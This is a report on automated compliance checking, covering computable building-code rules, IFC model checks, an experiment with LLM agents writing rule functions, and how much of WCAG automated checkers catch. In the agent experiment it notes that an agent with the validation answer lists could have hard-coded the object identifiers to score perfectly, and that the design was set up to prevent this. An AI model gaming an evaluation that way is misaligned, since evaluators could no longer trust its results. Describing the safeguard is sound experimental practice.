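Many written clauses are already proxies. The 1:20 limit stands in for the aim that people in wheelchairs can get to the building. New Zealand publishes official proxies for its performance goals, called Acceptable Solutions, and the authorities must accept a design that follows them. A design that departs from them may still be legal if the designer shows in some other way that it performs as required. A correct checker for Acceptable Solutions can therefore show that a design is acceptable on the points the checker covers, but a warning doesn't prove a breach of the Building Code. A proxy made up by a software company has no legal standing, so neither a pass nor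 a warning from it establishes whether a design complies.

The second option is to ask a person for the missing information and let the program do the rest. Shih and colleagues recommend this for the fire rules in the Building Code of Australia, which depend on the class of the building. A model might show a building full of meeting rooms without specifying whether it is an office (class 5) or a laboratory (class 8). Under the 2010 code, a two-storey building of either class may use the least fire-resistant type of construction. With that type, a fire compartment can cover up to 3,000 m² in an office but only 2,000 m² in a laboratory. A 2,500 m² compartment passes or fails depending on which class the user enters, so anyone relying on the report needs to see that entry.

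If nobody has answered yet, the checker needs a third result, like MISRA's "Possibly". Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier methods that can't return results such as "unknown" or "pending". Under the ramp rule, for example, a ramp whose length is missing from the model still passes at 1:25 and fails at 1:8, but at 1:15 the result depends on the length, so the checker should return "unknown". To catch similar missing data, Donkers and Petrova use a separate rule that every technical room must have a recorded floor area, because a Dutch fire clause they encode includes a 50 m² limit for such rooms.

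The third option is to leave the whole clause to a professional. Hjelseth and Nisbet recommend this for broad principles, such as a requirement that a design be environmentally friendly. They also say the software should identify these clauses and show them to the user, much as a guideline enforcement plan does for MISRA C.

Asking a person works well when the clause depends on one fact they can easily supply. A proxy makes sense when the parties can agree on a measure and accept some wrong results near the limit. Clauses that require weighing several considerations against each other usually need manual review.

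### How much of a building code is computable

Researchers have tried to measure how much of a code a program can handle. Häußler and colleagues examined 943 rules from the guidelines of Deutsche Bahn, the German railway company. They wanted to know how many they could express in two standard notations, one for flowcharts (BPMN) and one for decision tables (DMN). The answer varied widely between groups of guidelines:

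| Guideline group | Rules examined | Expressible | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 223 | 168 | 75% |
| 820 | 203 | 80 | 39% |
| 836 | 517 | 189 | 37% |
| Total | 943 | 437 | 46% |

Häußler and colleagues also cite work on England and Wales that found a computer could interpret 20% of the rule sets directly and another 47% with human help, while the remaining 33% could not be automated.

In New Zealand, Dimyadi and colleagues encoded about 80% of the normative text in 20 Acceptable Solutions and two related documents. Their preliminary tests suggested that a checker could use only half of the resulting rules without further human input. If the rules are spread evenly over the text, the usable half covers roughly 40% of it.

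Researchers studying other codes have focused less on a single percentage. Shih and colleagues give none for Australia and concentrate on the fire provisions that specify a solution, setting aside those that let designers propose their own. Zhang and El-Gohary (2018), in *A Clustering Approach for Analyzing the Computability of Building Code Requirements*, used machine learning to group sentences from the 2015 International Building Code, a model code from the United States, and then assessed how computable each type was. They note that some requirements inherently need human judgement.

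These figures shouldn't be used to rank countries, because even within the German study the computable share depends on how it is counted. By the study's criteria, 52% of the rules are automatable in principle, and 46% fit the chosen notations. The figure rises to 68% without the 309 rules that have no bearing on a digital model, such as those on how to structure a report. Some rules also look harder to automate than they are because they don't fit the notations. Only three of the 24 rules on keeping clear space along the track fit, but Häußler and colleagues explain that such checks are better done with clash detection, software that looks for objects that obstruct each other.

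In the New Zealand test, half the rules needed human input, mainly because the building model lacked detail. With a more detailed model, more of the same rules could be checked automatically. The units also differ: Häußler and colleagues count paragraphs of guidelines, Hettiarachchi and colleagues count sentences, and the New Zealand team counts encoded rules, several of which can come from one paragraph.

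As with MISRA C, the percentages also don't reflect how important each clause is, so someone deciding whether to accept a building would learn more from a list of the clauses the checker doesn't cover.

### Automating the translation

Translating clauses by hand is slow. The New Zealand project took six experts six months and produced 10,729 rules. Several people translated some of the same documents, and their versions differed, so the team had to choose preferred translations and share them as templates.

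Early attempts at automation used hand-written patterns to pick out phrases. One such system extracted numerical requirements from the 2009 International Building Code with 97% precision and 94% recall (Shi, Dang and colleagues, 2026, *Reinforcement learning to improve large language model-based automated code compliance systems*). But Hettiarachchi and colleagues explain that patterns written for one subject tend to work poorly on another. Machine learning can adapt more easily if it has enough training examples.

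CODE-ACCORD supplies such examples. Twelve annotators marked the things and properties in each sentence and the relations between them. In "A fire door must be self-closing", they would mark "fire door" and "self-closing" and link them with a "necessity" relation. The finished collection has 862 sentences, with 4,297 marked items and 4,329 relations. Every sentence is self-contained, which makes the collection suitable for training but easier than most of the regulations it comes from, since a program could do very well on it without following a cross-reference.

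Large language models can work from far fewer examples. Fuchs, Witbrock and colleagues (2024), in *Using Large Language Models for the Interpretation of Building Regulations*, gave GPT-3.5 a handful of translations into LegalRuleML, an open format for legal rules. Shi and colleagues put its F1 score at about 70%. F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
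```

A precision of 60% and a recall of 75%, for example, give an F1 of 67%.

In *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025) use language models to split legal text into small pieces and translate them into a logic of obligations and permissions. The logic is defeasible, meaning that a more specific rule can override a general one, which suits clauses with exceptions.

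Scores have since risen, at least on narrow tasks. In *Parsing Construction Standards into Machine-Processable Format*, Ammar and Emara (2026) trained a model on 1,007 sentences from German standards to extract requirements. It reached an F1 of 93% on test data and 88% on regulations it had not seen before. Even the higher score could still mean many incorrect rules. If a tool got each of the ramp clause's six marked phrases right 93% of the time, independently, it would get the whole clause right only about 65% of the time.

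Donkers and Petrova tested complete rules instead of phrases. Their language model first matches the words of a Dutch fire clause to a fixed dictionary, then writes the logic, and then the final rule. The logic step keeps the condition separate from the requirement, because language models tend to mix them up. Seven of the eight test cases produced working rules, and the eighth, which combined three paragraphs of the same article, succeeded only in part. Eight cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but a person can inspect the intermediate steps to see where a translation went wrong.

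Shi and colleagues used a larger set of 732 Singapore clauses, each paired with a tested program that checks it. They trained a small model to write each program's outline (the names and arrangement of its parts) and compared its outlines with the originals on 68 test clauses. They measured the difference by Jaccard distance, which is 0 if two sets of parts are identical and 1 if they share no parts. The small model scored 0.71, while five general models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, scored between 0.87 and 0.96.

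This is weaker evidence against the general models than it seems. The measure penalises a model for choosing a different name for the same function, and the general models had only one or two examples of the project's naming conventions. Human experts also differ from each other by about 0.63 on a related task. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the outlines represent the regulations correctly. The general models are also now about a year old.

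In *Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked at an earlier step, whether models understand the text at all. The best model correctly answered 90% of 400 multiple-choice questions about Hong Kong's fire code. Open questions were harder, and local architects and fire engineers rated the accuracy of five model versions' answers at between 57 and 65 out of 100. The experts disagreed so strongly about the answers to 32 of the 100 open questions that Qiu and colleagues left those questions out. A model can't just learn the accepted reading of such clauses from experts, because the experts may not agree on one.

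Rules that have to run on a real building model raise further problems. In *Integrating large language models and knowledge graphs for adaptive design review*, Alnuzha and Bloch (2026) produced working rules in 70% of 20 trials. For now, language models are best used to draft rules for someone who knows the regulation to review and test.

### Should regulators publish the rules themselves?

If every software company translates the code separately, each will make its own mistakes and have to keep up with every amendment. Users usually can't inspect the result. Dimyadi and colleagues therefore argue that the official body responsible for the written code, or a certified third party, should own a computable version and update both together. Each rule would have a key linking it to its source clause, and any checker could fetch the current version. The four researchers list a compliance-audit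 company as their affiliation, so they have a commercial interest in the idea, but their argument is strong. Translation also helps the regulator find faults in the text, as it did with the contradictions in New Zealand.

The worry is that the software version will replace the law in practice. Designers will work to whatever the official checker accepts, and busy officials may stop reading the clauses themselves. Whoever encodes "where practicable" would then decide what it means for the whole country, perhaps without the consultation that a change in the law would involve. The checker would also apply any encoding mistake, such as "more than 1.8 m" for "at least 1.8 m", to every applicant.

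How serious this is depends on what the checker is for. D-COM's *Digitisation of Requirements, Regulations and Compliance Checking Processes in the Built Environment*, a report by a British research network, distinguishes systems that advise designers from systems that decide whether a design complies. A mistaken warning from an advisory system wastes some of a designer's time, but a mistaken decision can block a lawful building or approve a dangerous one. The vast majority of people D-COM consulted thought automation was feasible and desirable, though some wanted human oversight. The network included companies that make checking software, and its respondents may have been more enthusiastic than the industry as a whole.

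Official computable rules still seem better than a collection of private ones, because everyone can inspect them and report errors. But where a rule differs from the written clause, the clause should prevail, and applicants should be able to appeal a result to someone with the authority to overrule the program. Regulators should also publish their test cases and label every proxy as a proxy. Where the law leaves a term to judgement, the computable version should refer the question to a named official.

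## Checking a building model against a building code

Once a clause has become a rule, a checker needs a building model that contains the facts the rule depends on. Eastman, Lee and colleagues (2009), in *Automatic rule-based checking of building designs*, examined five large industrial systems, all of which read IFC models. They divided checking into four steps: interpreting the rule, preparing the model, running the check and reporting the results.

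A building code might require every room of 50 m² or more to have at least two doors. To interpret this rule, someone has to decide what counts as a door. A pair of leaves in one frame might count as one door or two, and a door to a cupboard probably shouldn't count. To prepare the model, a person or a program has to establish each room's area and which doors open into it. Executing the check then means counting the doors in each large room. The report lists the large rooms with too few doors, so that a designer can find and fix them.

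Errors can enter at any step. *A Knowledge Representation Approach in BIM Rule Requirement Analysis* (Solihin and Eastman, 2016) reports that some rules in Singapore's e-PlanCheck went through several revisions because reviewers read them differently. Analysts recorded each agreed reading in a document with diagrams, exceptions and a list of the data the model had to contain. The programmers who worked from these documents had not taken part in the interpretation, and Solihin and Eastman recall plenty of cases where meaning was "lost in translation".

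A checker can report results wrongly even when a rule's logic is right. English guidance prefers corridors 1.8 m wide but accepts 1.2 m if there are passing spaces 1.8 m square. Warren, in *Parametric Modelling in Construction*, shows two logically equivalent ways of writing this rule for Solibri, a widely used commercial checker. They gave different results because Solibri reported only the last condition that a corridor had passed. Careful testing exposes such problems, but most of the 92 respondents to Warren's survey had either a voluntary system for validating new rules or none.

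### What an IFC file holds

An IFC file lists the objects in a building. Each object has a type, such as door or stair, and a unique identifier. It usually has a shape and some properties, which come in named sets. Relations between objects have entries of their own. In simplified form, part of a file might look like this, with lengths in metres:

```
IfcStair   "Main stair"
    Pset_StairCommon:  RiserHeight = 0.175   TreadLength = 0.280
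IfcSpace   "Meeting hall"
    Area = 64
IfcDoor    "Door 12"
    Width = 0.915
IfcRelSpaceBoundary
    links "Meeting hall" to "Door 12"
```

A program that relies on `IfcRelSpaceBoundary` entries finds only the doors that the file links to a hall, even if a person looking at a 3D view can see others. If the building code requires two doors and the software that exported the model left out the link to one of them, the program wrongly reports a breach.

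Other faults have different effects:

| Fault in the model | Example | What a simple checker may do |
|---|---|---|
| Missing property | A bedroom has no recorded area | Fail the room or skip it |
| Misnamed property | A floor slab's thickness has a German label | Fail the slab or skip it |
| Wrong value | A riser height is 0.55 m in the data but 0.18 m in the design | Report a breach that doesn't exist |
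| Missing relation | Nothing links a hall to its second door | Report too few doors |
| Wrong type of object | A door appears as a generic object | Never apply the door rules to it |

The German label and the wrong riser height come from *Assessing the Viability of LLM Agents for Generating Reusable Compliance Checking Functions* (Fuchs, Hellin and Borrmann, 2026). CORENET X's *Essential Points for Model Quality* lists similar faults, such as missing components, wrong object types and incomplete property sets, among the problems that frequently cause failed checks, delays and rework in Singapore.

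When a model lacks a value that a rule needs, the result depends on how the programmer chose to handle missing values. *Developing a Linked-Data-Based Framework for Regulation Compliance Checking in Architectural Design* (Yi, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) describes an add-on for the design program Revit that checks houses against China's 2025 residential code. One rule requires a habitable room to have at least 6.5 m² of floor. In a trial on a two-family house, the add-on's report included the warning "usableArea: Missing or 0". This is a useful warning about the model, but it doesn't show that any room is too small. A checker that skipped rooms without an area would print no warning about them, and a reader might assume that every room was large enough.

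### Specifying the data a model must carry

An Information Delivery Specification (IDS) is a file that states what data a model must contain, in a form that a program can check. Each entry names the objects it covers and what they need. An entry for stairs could look like this in outline:

```
Applies to:  every IfcStair
Requires:    a property called RiserHeight
             in the set Pset_StairCommon
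             whose value is a length
```

The recipient can give designers this file at the start of a project so they can check their models before submitting them. buildingSMART's *GeoBIM solutions for the Digital Building Permit process* describes a workflow from CHEK, a European project on digital building permits, in which a program validates the submitted data against an IDS before running the building rules. This makes it more likely that the properties used by the rules are present and correctly named.

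An IDS would catch the missing room area and the German label if it had entries for those properties. It could also catch the riser height of 0.55 m if the entry limited values to a sensible range. But if the data gives 0.175 m for a stair with risers of 0.190 m, the value passes because it is within the range. An entry for doors also won't catch a door that the file lists as a generic object, because the entry covers only objects labelled as doors.

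Fuchs and colleagues point out that precise data requirements shift work onto the person who makes the model. The alternative is semantic enrichment, in which a program derives missing information from what the model contains. It might calculate a room's area from its walls, or identify a door by its shape and position. This saves the modeller work, but it remains an open research problem, and a wrong inference can lead to a wrong result.

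Readers can easily confuse an IDS check with a building-code check because both can end in "pass". A model can pass an IDS check because it has every required property, yet contain a stair that is far too steep for the building code.

### Reading, relating and constructing

In 2015, Solihin and Eastman sorted building rules into four classes by what a program needs in order to check them. With examples added, the classes that Warren lists look like this:

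| Class | What the program needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data that the model states explicitly | Stair risers are between 100 and 180 mm high |
| 2 | Simple values or relations that it can derive | Rooms of 50 m² or more have at least two doors |
| 3 | Extra structures, such as helper geometry | There is enough clear space in front of each door |
| 4 | Proof that a proposed solution works | A simulation shows that everyone can escape a fire in time |

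For the riser rule, the program reads one number and compares it with two limits. The rule on large rooms takes more work because the program has to follow relations from each room to its doors. The rule on clear space is harder still because the model contains the door and the objects around it but does not represent the space. The program has to construct a box of the required size in front of the door and test whether a wall, column or piece of furniture overlaps it.

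These classes assume the model already contains the data. If a stair has no recorded riser height, the program has to calculate it from the stair's shape, so even a class 1 rule can require geometric calculation.

A lobby with a hinged door at each end shows what a class 3 check involves. One of the US accessibility rules that Fuchs and colleagues used requires at least 1,220 mm (48 inches) between two such doors. Guidance from the International Code Council, which publishes model building codes, explains that a wheelchair user must fit between the doors without being in the way of a door's swing. The program therefore has to subtract the width of any door that opens into the lobby:

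```
clear length = distance between the closed doors
               - width of each door that opens into the lobby
```

Suppose the closed doors are 2,000 mm apart and each is 915 mm wide:

| Doors that open into the lobby | Calculation | Clear length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 2,000 mm | Pass |
| One | 2,000 − 915 | 1,085 mm | Fail |
| Both | 2,000 − 915 − 915 | 170 mm | Fail |

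A program that measured only between the closed doors would get 2,000 mm for all three lobbies and pass them. To get the right answer, a program has to find pairs of doors that share a lobby, read their widths and work out which way they open. Any of these details may be wrong in the model. Solibri can report issues such as doors with an invalid opening direction or no relation to a wall.

A lobby can pass this check and still be inaccessible. The International Code Council's guidance also requires a turning circle, which may generally overlap the swing of a door by up to 12 inches. Under the same guidance, the minimum dimensions don't apply to doors recessed in thicker walls, where a wheelchair user may need extra room at the side to push or pull the door. A program with only the 1,220 mm rule would pass such a lobby without checking the wall's thickness.

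### An experiment with agents that write checks

Programming each rule by hand takes a lot of skilled work. Solibri reduces this work with ready-made rule templates in which users set the limits, but checks that don't fit a template require custom programming. Users also can't see how the built-in rules work. Fuchs and colleagues tested whether agents based on a language model could write the checks instead. An agent would write each check once, as a Python function that could run on any IFC model without a language model. Such a function gives the same result every time, and a programmer can read and correct it.

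The experiment covered 16 rules: three in class 1, seven in class 2 and six in class 3. Seven of the 16 came from rule sets for US accessibility standards, and the rest from Solibri's more general checks on models and spaces. Fuchs and colleagues divided 12 building models equally into training, validation and test sets. They ran Solibri on all 12 models and treated the objects it flagged as the correct answers.

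For each rule, the agent received the text, the limits and the correct answers for the four training models. It had up to 15 rounds to write code, run it on those models and revise it. The finished function then ran on the validation models. If its answers were not perfect, a second agent looked for the cause and could ask the first agent to try again, up to twice. Finally, Fuchs and colleagues ran the saved function on the four test models.

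The agent that wrote the functions did not see the correct answers for the validation models. Each answer was a list of identifiers for the objects that break the rule, so an agent with that list could have written a function that returned the identifiers and scored perfectly without checking anything. The second agent was therefore told to pass on only general advice about what had gone wrong. The test models still provide better evidence, because the first agent revised its functions in response to mistakes on the validation models but received no feedback from the test models.

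Fuchs and colleagues scored the functions by F1, which combines precision and recall. For each rule, they added up the correct warnings, false alarms and missed breaches over all four models in a set, and calculated one F1 from the totals. They then averaged these scores over the rules. On the test set, for example, 25 objects broke the rule that large rooms need two doors. The function for that rule had a precision of 80% and a recall of 16%, which works out at five warnings, four of them correct. Its F1 was 0.27.

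Here are the averages for each class:

| Class | Number of rules | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| All | 16 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

Scores varied widely between rules, which the averages don't show. On the test models, four functions scored 1.00, six scored 0.00 and the other six fell in between. Of the four with perfect scores, one found all 124 objects that broke a rule on floor levels, and another found all 18 misplaced doors and windows. The other two had only two breaches each to find, so there is much less evidence behind their scores.

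Class 3 was hardest mainly because the agent tended to use rough approximations, such as drawing a simple box around a complicated shape, which could work on the training models and fail on others. But the function that checked for a wheelchair turning circle, also a geometric task, scored 1.00 on the test models. Fuchs and colleagues explain that fitting a circle into a floor plan requires no assumptions about how a particular model was made. Rules that required door swings or clearance zones remained difficult.

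### The slab check that missed everything

One of the zeros was for a class 1 rule, which should have been among the easiest. The rule requires floor slabs to be between 0.30 and 1.0 m thick. In about three minutes, the agent wrote a function that found all 14 breaches in the training models, a score of 1.00. On the test models, the function found none of the three breaches and scored 0.00. The thickness was in the data, but under the German label *Dicke*, which the function didn't check.

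Adding *Dicke* to the function would fix this case, but the next model might have French labels. A better function would return "unknown" for any slab whose thickness it couldn't find. The experiment did not allow that answer, because each function had to return a list of objects that break the rule. A slab with no readable thickness had to be either listed as a breach or left off the list, as a compliant slab would be.

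The validation step did not catch the mistake because none of the four validation models had a slab of the wrong thickness. The function reported no breaches, scored 1.00 and went forward without another attempt. The same thing happened with the rule on doors in series. That function had found none of the eight breaches in the training models, but it scored 1.00 because the validation models had no breaches of that rule. It then missed both breaches in the test models.

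Four of the 16 rules had no breaches in the validation models, and the functions for all four scored 1.00. Without these rules, the validation average falls from 0.54 to 0.39, while the training average for the remaining 12 is still 0.54. Fuchs and colleagues take the similar overall scores on training and validation as a sign that the feedback helped the functions work on new buildings, but the scores for the 12 rules make that less convincing. Validation models should include breaches of each rule, because a function that never reports anything will pass a test on compliant buildings.

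Fuchs and colleagues pooled the counts from the four test models, which also helps keep a function from scoring well just by reporting nothing. If they had averaged the models' scores instead, the slab function would have scored 0.75 because it correctly reported nothing on three of them.

### Treating Solibri as the truth

Solibri provided answers for thousands of objects without experts having to inspect each one. But the scores measure agreement with Solibri, so if the agent's function finds a breach that Solibri misses, it counts as a false positive. The function can still score 1.00 when both miss a breach.

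The agent also had to guess at parts of Solibri's behaviour. For example, the description it received of one rule prohibited components from being incorrectly inside a room. Solibri's version also flags rooms that don't properly touch the floor below, so a function that followed the description exactly would lose points. Hidden requirements like this may explain some of the low scores as much as bad programming does, and Fuchs and colleagues acknowledge that the two checkers may interpret rules differently.

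A perfect score would be good evidence that a function could replace Solibri on similar models. To find out whether the function applies the accessibility standard correctly, qualified people would have to independently judge a sample of objects, including some that neither program flagged. Fuchs and colleagues recommend that future datasets use several sources and methods to establish the correct answers.

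The experiment used only one language model, GLM-4.7, which newer ones have since overtaken, so current agents might write better functions. They would still need information about what a building model's properties mean. An IDS that specified the name of the thickness property would have prevented the slab failure, even with the same agent. For now, the results support using agents to draft simple checks for building models with consistent data, with a person testing each function on buildings that break the rule.

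### How permit authorities use the checks

Singapore's CORENET X still checks only the quality of models, not whether designs meet the regulations. The quality check looks for missing data and for models from different disciplines that don't line up. According to CORENET X, a separate, earlier check rejects files that other programs can't process, such as corrupted files or those in an outdated version of IFC.

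Designers can run the quality check before they submit a model, and the portal has a separate version for formal submissions. According to CORENET X's *Release Notes* (2026), a March update stops the check from starting if a model has errors that need fixing first. It also limits how many preliminary checks each project can run, depending on server capacity.

People remain responsible for the design and its approval. In Singapore, BCA's *QP's Statutory Responsibilities* explains that the developer must appoint a Qualified Person, who is responsible for the relevant parts of the submission. Approval has several stages, called gateways, and BCA's *New regulatory approval process* states that each agency's technical department takes part in any gateway that involves its requirements. A clean quality report mainly means that these officials have a model they can review.

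Estonia has gone further with automated checks of the design, though few applicants have used them. Raitviir's (2026) presentation on the national system describes 47 automated checks that cover all 78 municipalities. The system went live in 2024, but Raitviir reports only four BIM-based permits, with about five more in process. Some checks read properties, while others divide a building into small cubes to analyse its spaces. Officials still make the decision. Estonia built its own software instead of buying a commercial platform, which gives it more control but means that maintenance depends on continued political support and funding.

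According to the Confederation of Finnish Construction Industries RT (2026), applicants in Finland have had to submit permit data in machine-readable form since 1 January 2026, but they don't have to submit a BIM model. In the municipality of Tuusula, applicants can either upload PDF drawings and type the key information into a form or submit an IFC model with standardised content (Tuusula, *Information model-based permit processing*). Only the second option gives a checker a building model to check. The Confederation's *Perceived benefits dictate the pace of change* (2026) summarises a panel discussion that raised faster processing of BIM applications as a possible incentive.

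Finnish authorities have also worked with Solibri on turning the law into rules. According to Solibri, the team and a group of experts chose which requirements to check, mainly accessibility, user safety, and some acoustic and thermal requirements. The company sells the checker, so its account is better evidence of what the project attempted than of how well the rules work. *Development of openBIM based building code compliance checks* (Urban, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for developing and validating checks within Vienna's permit process, where the law limits the options as much as the technology does.

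Officials also have to decide cases that a program can't. In the CHEK workflow, a rule can return "discussable" instead of pass or fail, and the municipality then judges the point. Singapore's planning forms have fields for approved waivers, so a design may lawfully depart from a requirement even when a checker applies it correctly. Someone still has to decide what vague clauses require and whether the model credibly describes the project.

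### The model and the finished building

Even a complete and correct check of a model applies only to the design. Suppose the lobby passes because both doors open outwards, leaving a clear length of 2,000 mm. If a builder hangs one door to open inwards, the clear length falls to 1,085 mm and the lobby breaks the rule, but the design would still pass the check.

An as-built model describes the building after construction, and it can help if someone updates it from the building itself. The CHEK workflow includes such updates after the permit, and the Finnish decree on building models (Finlex) covers as-built models as well as designs. But a program can't tell whether the person updating the model measured the doors or copied their dimensions from the design.

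Singapore treats inspection as a separate task from checking the model. In September 2026 it announced a scheme for virtual inspections across government agencies, according to AsiaOne's *Built environment sector to get 'Iron Man' upgrade with robot leasing scheme* (2026). Remote inspection may save officials a journey, but they still need to check details of the building, such as which way the doors open.

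## Measuring how much of a standard a passing check covers

Fuchs and colleagues could only measure their functions against another checker. Researchers have been able to test website checkers more thoroughly, because the standard is public, many of the checkers are free, and experts have audited some of the same pages by hand. The standard, the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), sets out what a page needs so that people with disabilities can use it. Each clause is called a "success criterion". To conform to WCAG 2.1 at level AA, a page must meet whichever of 50 criteria apply to it.

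A clean report from an accessibility checker can leave three gaps:

| Gap | Example on a web page | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| A clause has no rule | Nothing checks whether the Tab key moves through the page in a sensible order | Count the clauses without rules |
| The tool misses a breach of a rule | The tool checks text contrast but doesn't notice that a filter has faded the text | Plant known breaches, or compare the tool with an expert audit |
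| The work satisfies every clause but defeats their purpose | Every field has a correct label, but the form is so confusing that a blind user gives up | Have experts or users judge work that passed |

The third gap also exists in code. For example, the line `int x = 0;` satisfied MISRA's rule but could still lead to a false sensor reading.

### Counting clauses

Deque develops axe-core, a widely used open-source accessibility checker. Deque's *The Automated Accessibility Coverage Report* combines results from axe-core with manual findings from over 2,000 audits. The automated tests found issues under 16 of the 50 accessibility criteria, or 32%. A clean axe-core report is therefore not evidence that a page meets the other 34.

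This count is easy to make, but it treats a criterion as covered even if the tool finds only a few of the breaches. One of the 16 is the Keyboard criterion, which requires that people can operate a page without a mouse. Of the 9,412 keyboard issues in the audits, axe-core found 234, or 2.5%. Its best result on any criterion was 92%, for the requirement that a page state its language.

Partial coverage is often unavoidable. WCAG requires images to have a text alternative that conveys their purpose. A program can check that the text exists, but `alt="picture.png"` would pass that check and give a blind user no useful information. A useful count therefore separates clauses the tool covers fully, partly and not at all, as a MISRA enforcement plan does.

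### Planting known breaches

Testers can measure how many breaches a tool misses by planting some and seeing which ones it reports. Accessibility specialists at the UK Government Digital Service planted 143 barriers, in 19 categories, on a page they called the world's least accessible, then ran ten tools on it. According to *What we found when we tested tools on the world’s least-accessible webpage* (2017), the best tool found 37% of the barriers and the worst found 17%. Together, the ten tools missed 42 barriers (29%), including links distinguished from other text only by colour.

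GDS later extended the test to 13 tools. *How do automated accessibility checkers compare?*, last updated in April 2018, reports that the tools found between 13% and 40% of 142 barriers. Some tools also prompt a person to look at possible barriers, which only helps if somebody follows up. With those prompts included, FAE had the highest score, rising from 28% to 50%.

Different tools find different problems. Together, the ten tools in the first GDS test found 71% of the barriers, almost twice as many as the best tool alone. Pool (2023), in *Accessibility Metatesting*, compared nine tools on 121 real pages and found that any two tools' findings overlapped only partly. A clean report from one tool is therefore weak evidence that a second tool would find nothing.

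The main weakness of a planted test is that the result depends on which breaches the testers choose. Wilco Fiers, who helped lead a group developing common test rules, commented under the GDS article that nobody builds pages like the one in the test. Another commenter, Steve Green, pointed out that the test page had no date pickers, carousels or custom form controls, which cause many serious problems and which tools handle poorly. Green thought the tools would score much worse in practice. Planted bugs in code can also make tools look better than they are. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code* (2022) explains that such bugs are relatively easy to spot because they usually involve a small change to a single instruction.

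A more realistic test produced far lower scores. Equal Entry's *A Comparison of Automated Testing Tools for Digital Accessibility* reports how six scanners performed on a 31-page online shop that testers built with 104 defects. There was at least one defect for each of the 47 criteria that apply to a shop, and each defect occurred only once. Each scanner found between 4 and 11 defects, or 3.8% to 10.6%.

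The scanners also differed in how many false positives they reported, so the length of a report was a poor guide to a scanner's quality. Scanner D reported 11 real defects and 2 false ones, a precision of 85%. Scanner F, the worst of the scanners, produced the longest report, with 4 real defects and 474 false ones, a precision of less than 1%.

Evinced, which makes a competing tool, paid for the test and left out its own products. The scanners are not named, because many of their licences forbid publishing benchmarks. This makes the results hard to check, but the test's design explains much of the difference from the GDS figures.

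### Comparing tools with expert audits

Researchers who use expert audits of real pages don't have to choose which breaches to plant. In *Agentic Web Accessibility Auditing*, Mishra, Karthik and colleagues (2026) used audit reports on 24 pages from 11 scholarly websites to make 250 records, each covering one criterion on one page. The auditors had reported a breach in 78 of these. The researchers then ran axe-core and a set of AI agents on saved copies of the pages. Each agent checked one criterion and could press keys, operate controls and take screenshots.

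| Criterion | Breaches in the audits | Found by axe-core | Found by AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, Role, Value | 17 | 16 | 17 |
| Info and Relationships | 17 | 8 | 14 |
| Non-text Content | 8 | 1 | 6 |
| Keyboard | 8 | 0 | 7 |
| Focus Order | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| Ten other criteria | 21 | 3 | 17 |
| Total | 78 | 28 (36%) | 67 (86%) |

Overall recall was 36%, but it differed sharply between types of breach. Axe-core found almost every breach of Name, Role, Value, which requires a page's code to identify each control for software such as screen readers. It found none of the 15 breaches involving keyboard use or focus order, the order in which the Tab key moves between controls. Many of these only show up when someone tries to use the page. After a clean axe-core report, a reviewer with limited time should start by testing the page using only the keyboard.

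The agents found far more breaches than axe-core, but their precision was 56%, compared with 90% for axe-core. Their true precision may be higher. Mishra and colleagues assumed that a page met a criterion if the audit report listed no breach, although the auditors may not have tested everything. The researchers marked 27 of the agents' 53 apparent false positives as possible real breaches. If all 27 were real, the agents' precision would be 78%.

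Some of the auditors' findings had come from axe-core, which inflated its recall. Without those findings, its recall falls to 28%. The agents also had an advantage, because Mishra and colleagues had developed them partly on the same pages. On the five pages not used in development, the agents found 14 of 15 breaches and axe-core found 6.

### Why counting by volume gives a higher score

Deque reports that automated tests found 57% of the 294,958 issues in its audits. The same data gave 32% when the unit was a criterion with any automated findings. The 57% is higher because a few kinds of issue are extremely common, and tools are good at finding most of them:

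| Criterion | Share of all issues | Share found automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast (Minimum) | 30% | 83% |
| Name, Role, Value | 16% | 54% |
| Info and Relationships | 12% | 45% |
| Parsing | 12% | 90% |
| Non-text Content | 8% | 68% |
| Focus Order | 3% | 0% |
| Keyboard | 3% | 2% |

Counting issues by volume weights each criterion by how often people break it. Contrast contributes 25 of the 57 percentage points (30% × 83%). If every criterion with at least one issue counted equally, the average share found automatically would be about 12%, close to the 10.6% that the best scanner achieved in Equal Entry's test, where no defect occurred more than once.

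The 57% figure also needs updating. HTTP Archive's annual survey of the web notes that WCAG 2.2 no longer includes Parsing, a criterion that dealt with errors in a page's code. Without it, Deque's figure falls to 53%. The total includes only issues that the tool or an auditor found, so any issues that both missed inflate the tool's share.

Deque sells accessibility tools and wrote its report to challenge the common claim that automation covers only 20% to 30%. Its argument for counting by volume is reasonable for planning repairs, because ten missing labels breach one criterion but a developer usually has to fix them one at a time.

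Someone deciding whether a page meets the standard needs a measure other than the share of issues a tool finds. Suppose a page has 99 contrast faults and one control that keyboard users can't leave. A tool that finds all the contrast faults has found 99% of the issues but only one of the two breached criteria. After the developer fixes everything the tool reports, the page still fails the standard because keyboard users can still get stuck.

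*Flow-A11y* (2026) reports current estimates that automated tools catch roughly 30% to 57% of real WCAG failures. The top figure matches Deque's, which is based on the volume of failures, so it shouldn't be read as the share of the standard that a tool covers.

### A perfect score on an unusable page

Google's Lighthouse, a tool built into the Chrome browser, runs some of axe-core's rules and gives a page an accessibility score out of 100. In 2019 the web developer Manuel Matuzović set out to make a page as inaccessible as possible without losing any points. Matuzović's *Building the most inaccessible site possible with a perfect Lighthouse score* starts with a simple, accessible page containing some text, a link and a form, then excludes one group of users after another:

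- An attribute called `aria-hidden` hid the whole page from screen readers.
- A short script cancelled every key press, so nobody could use the keyboard.
- Two style settings removed the mouse pointer and stopped clicks from working.
- Another setting made the page 97% transparent, so that almost nobody could read it.

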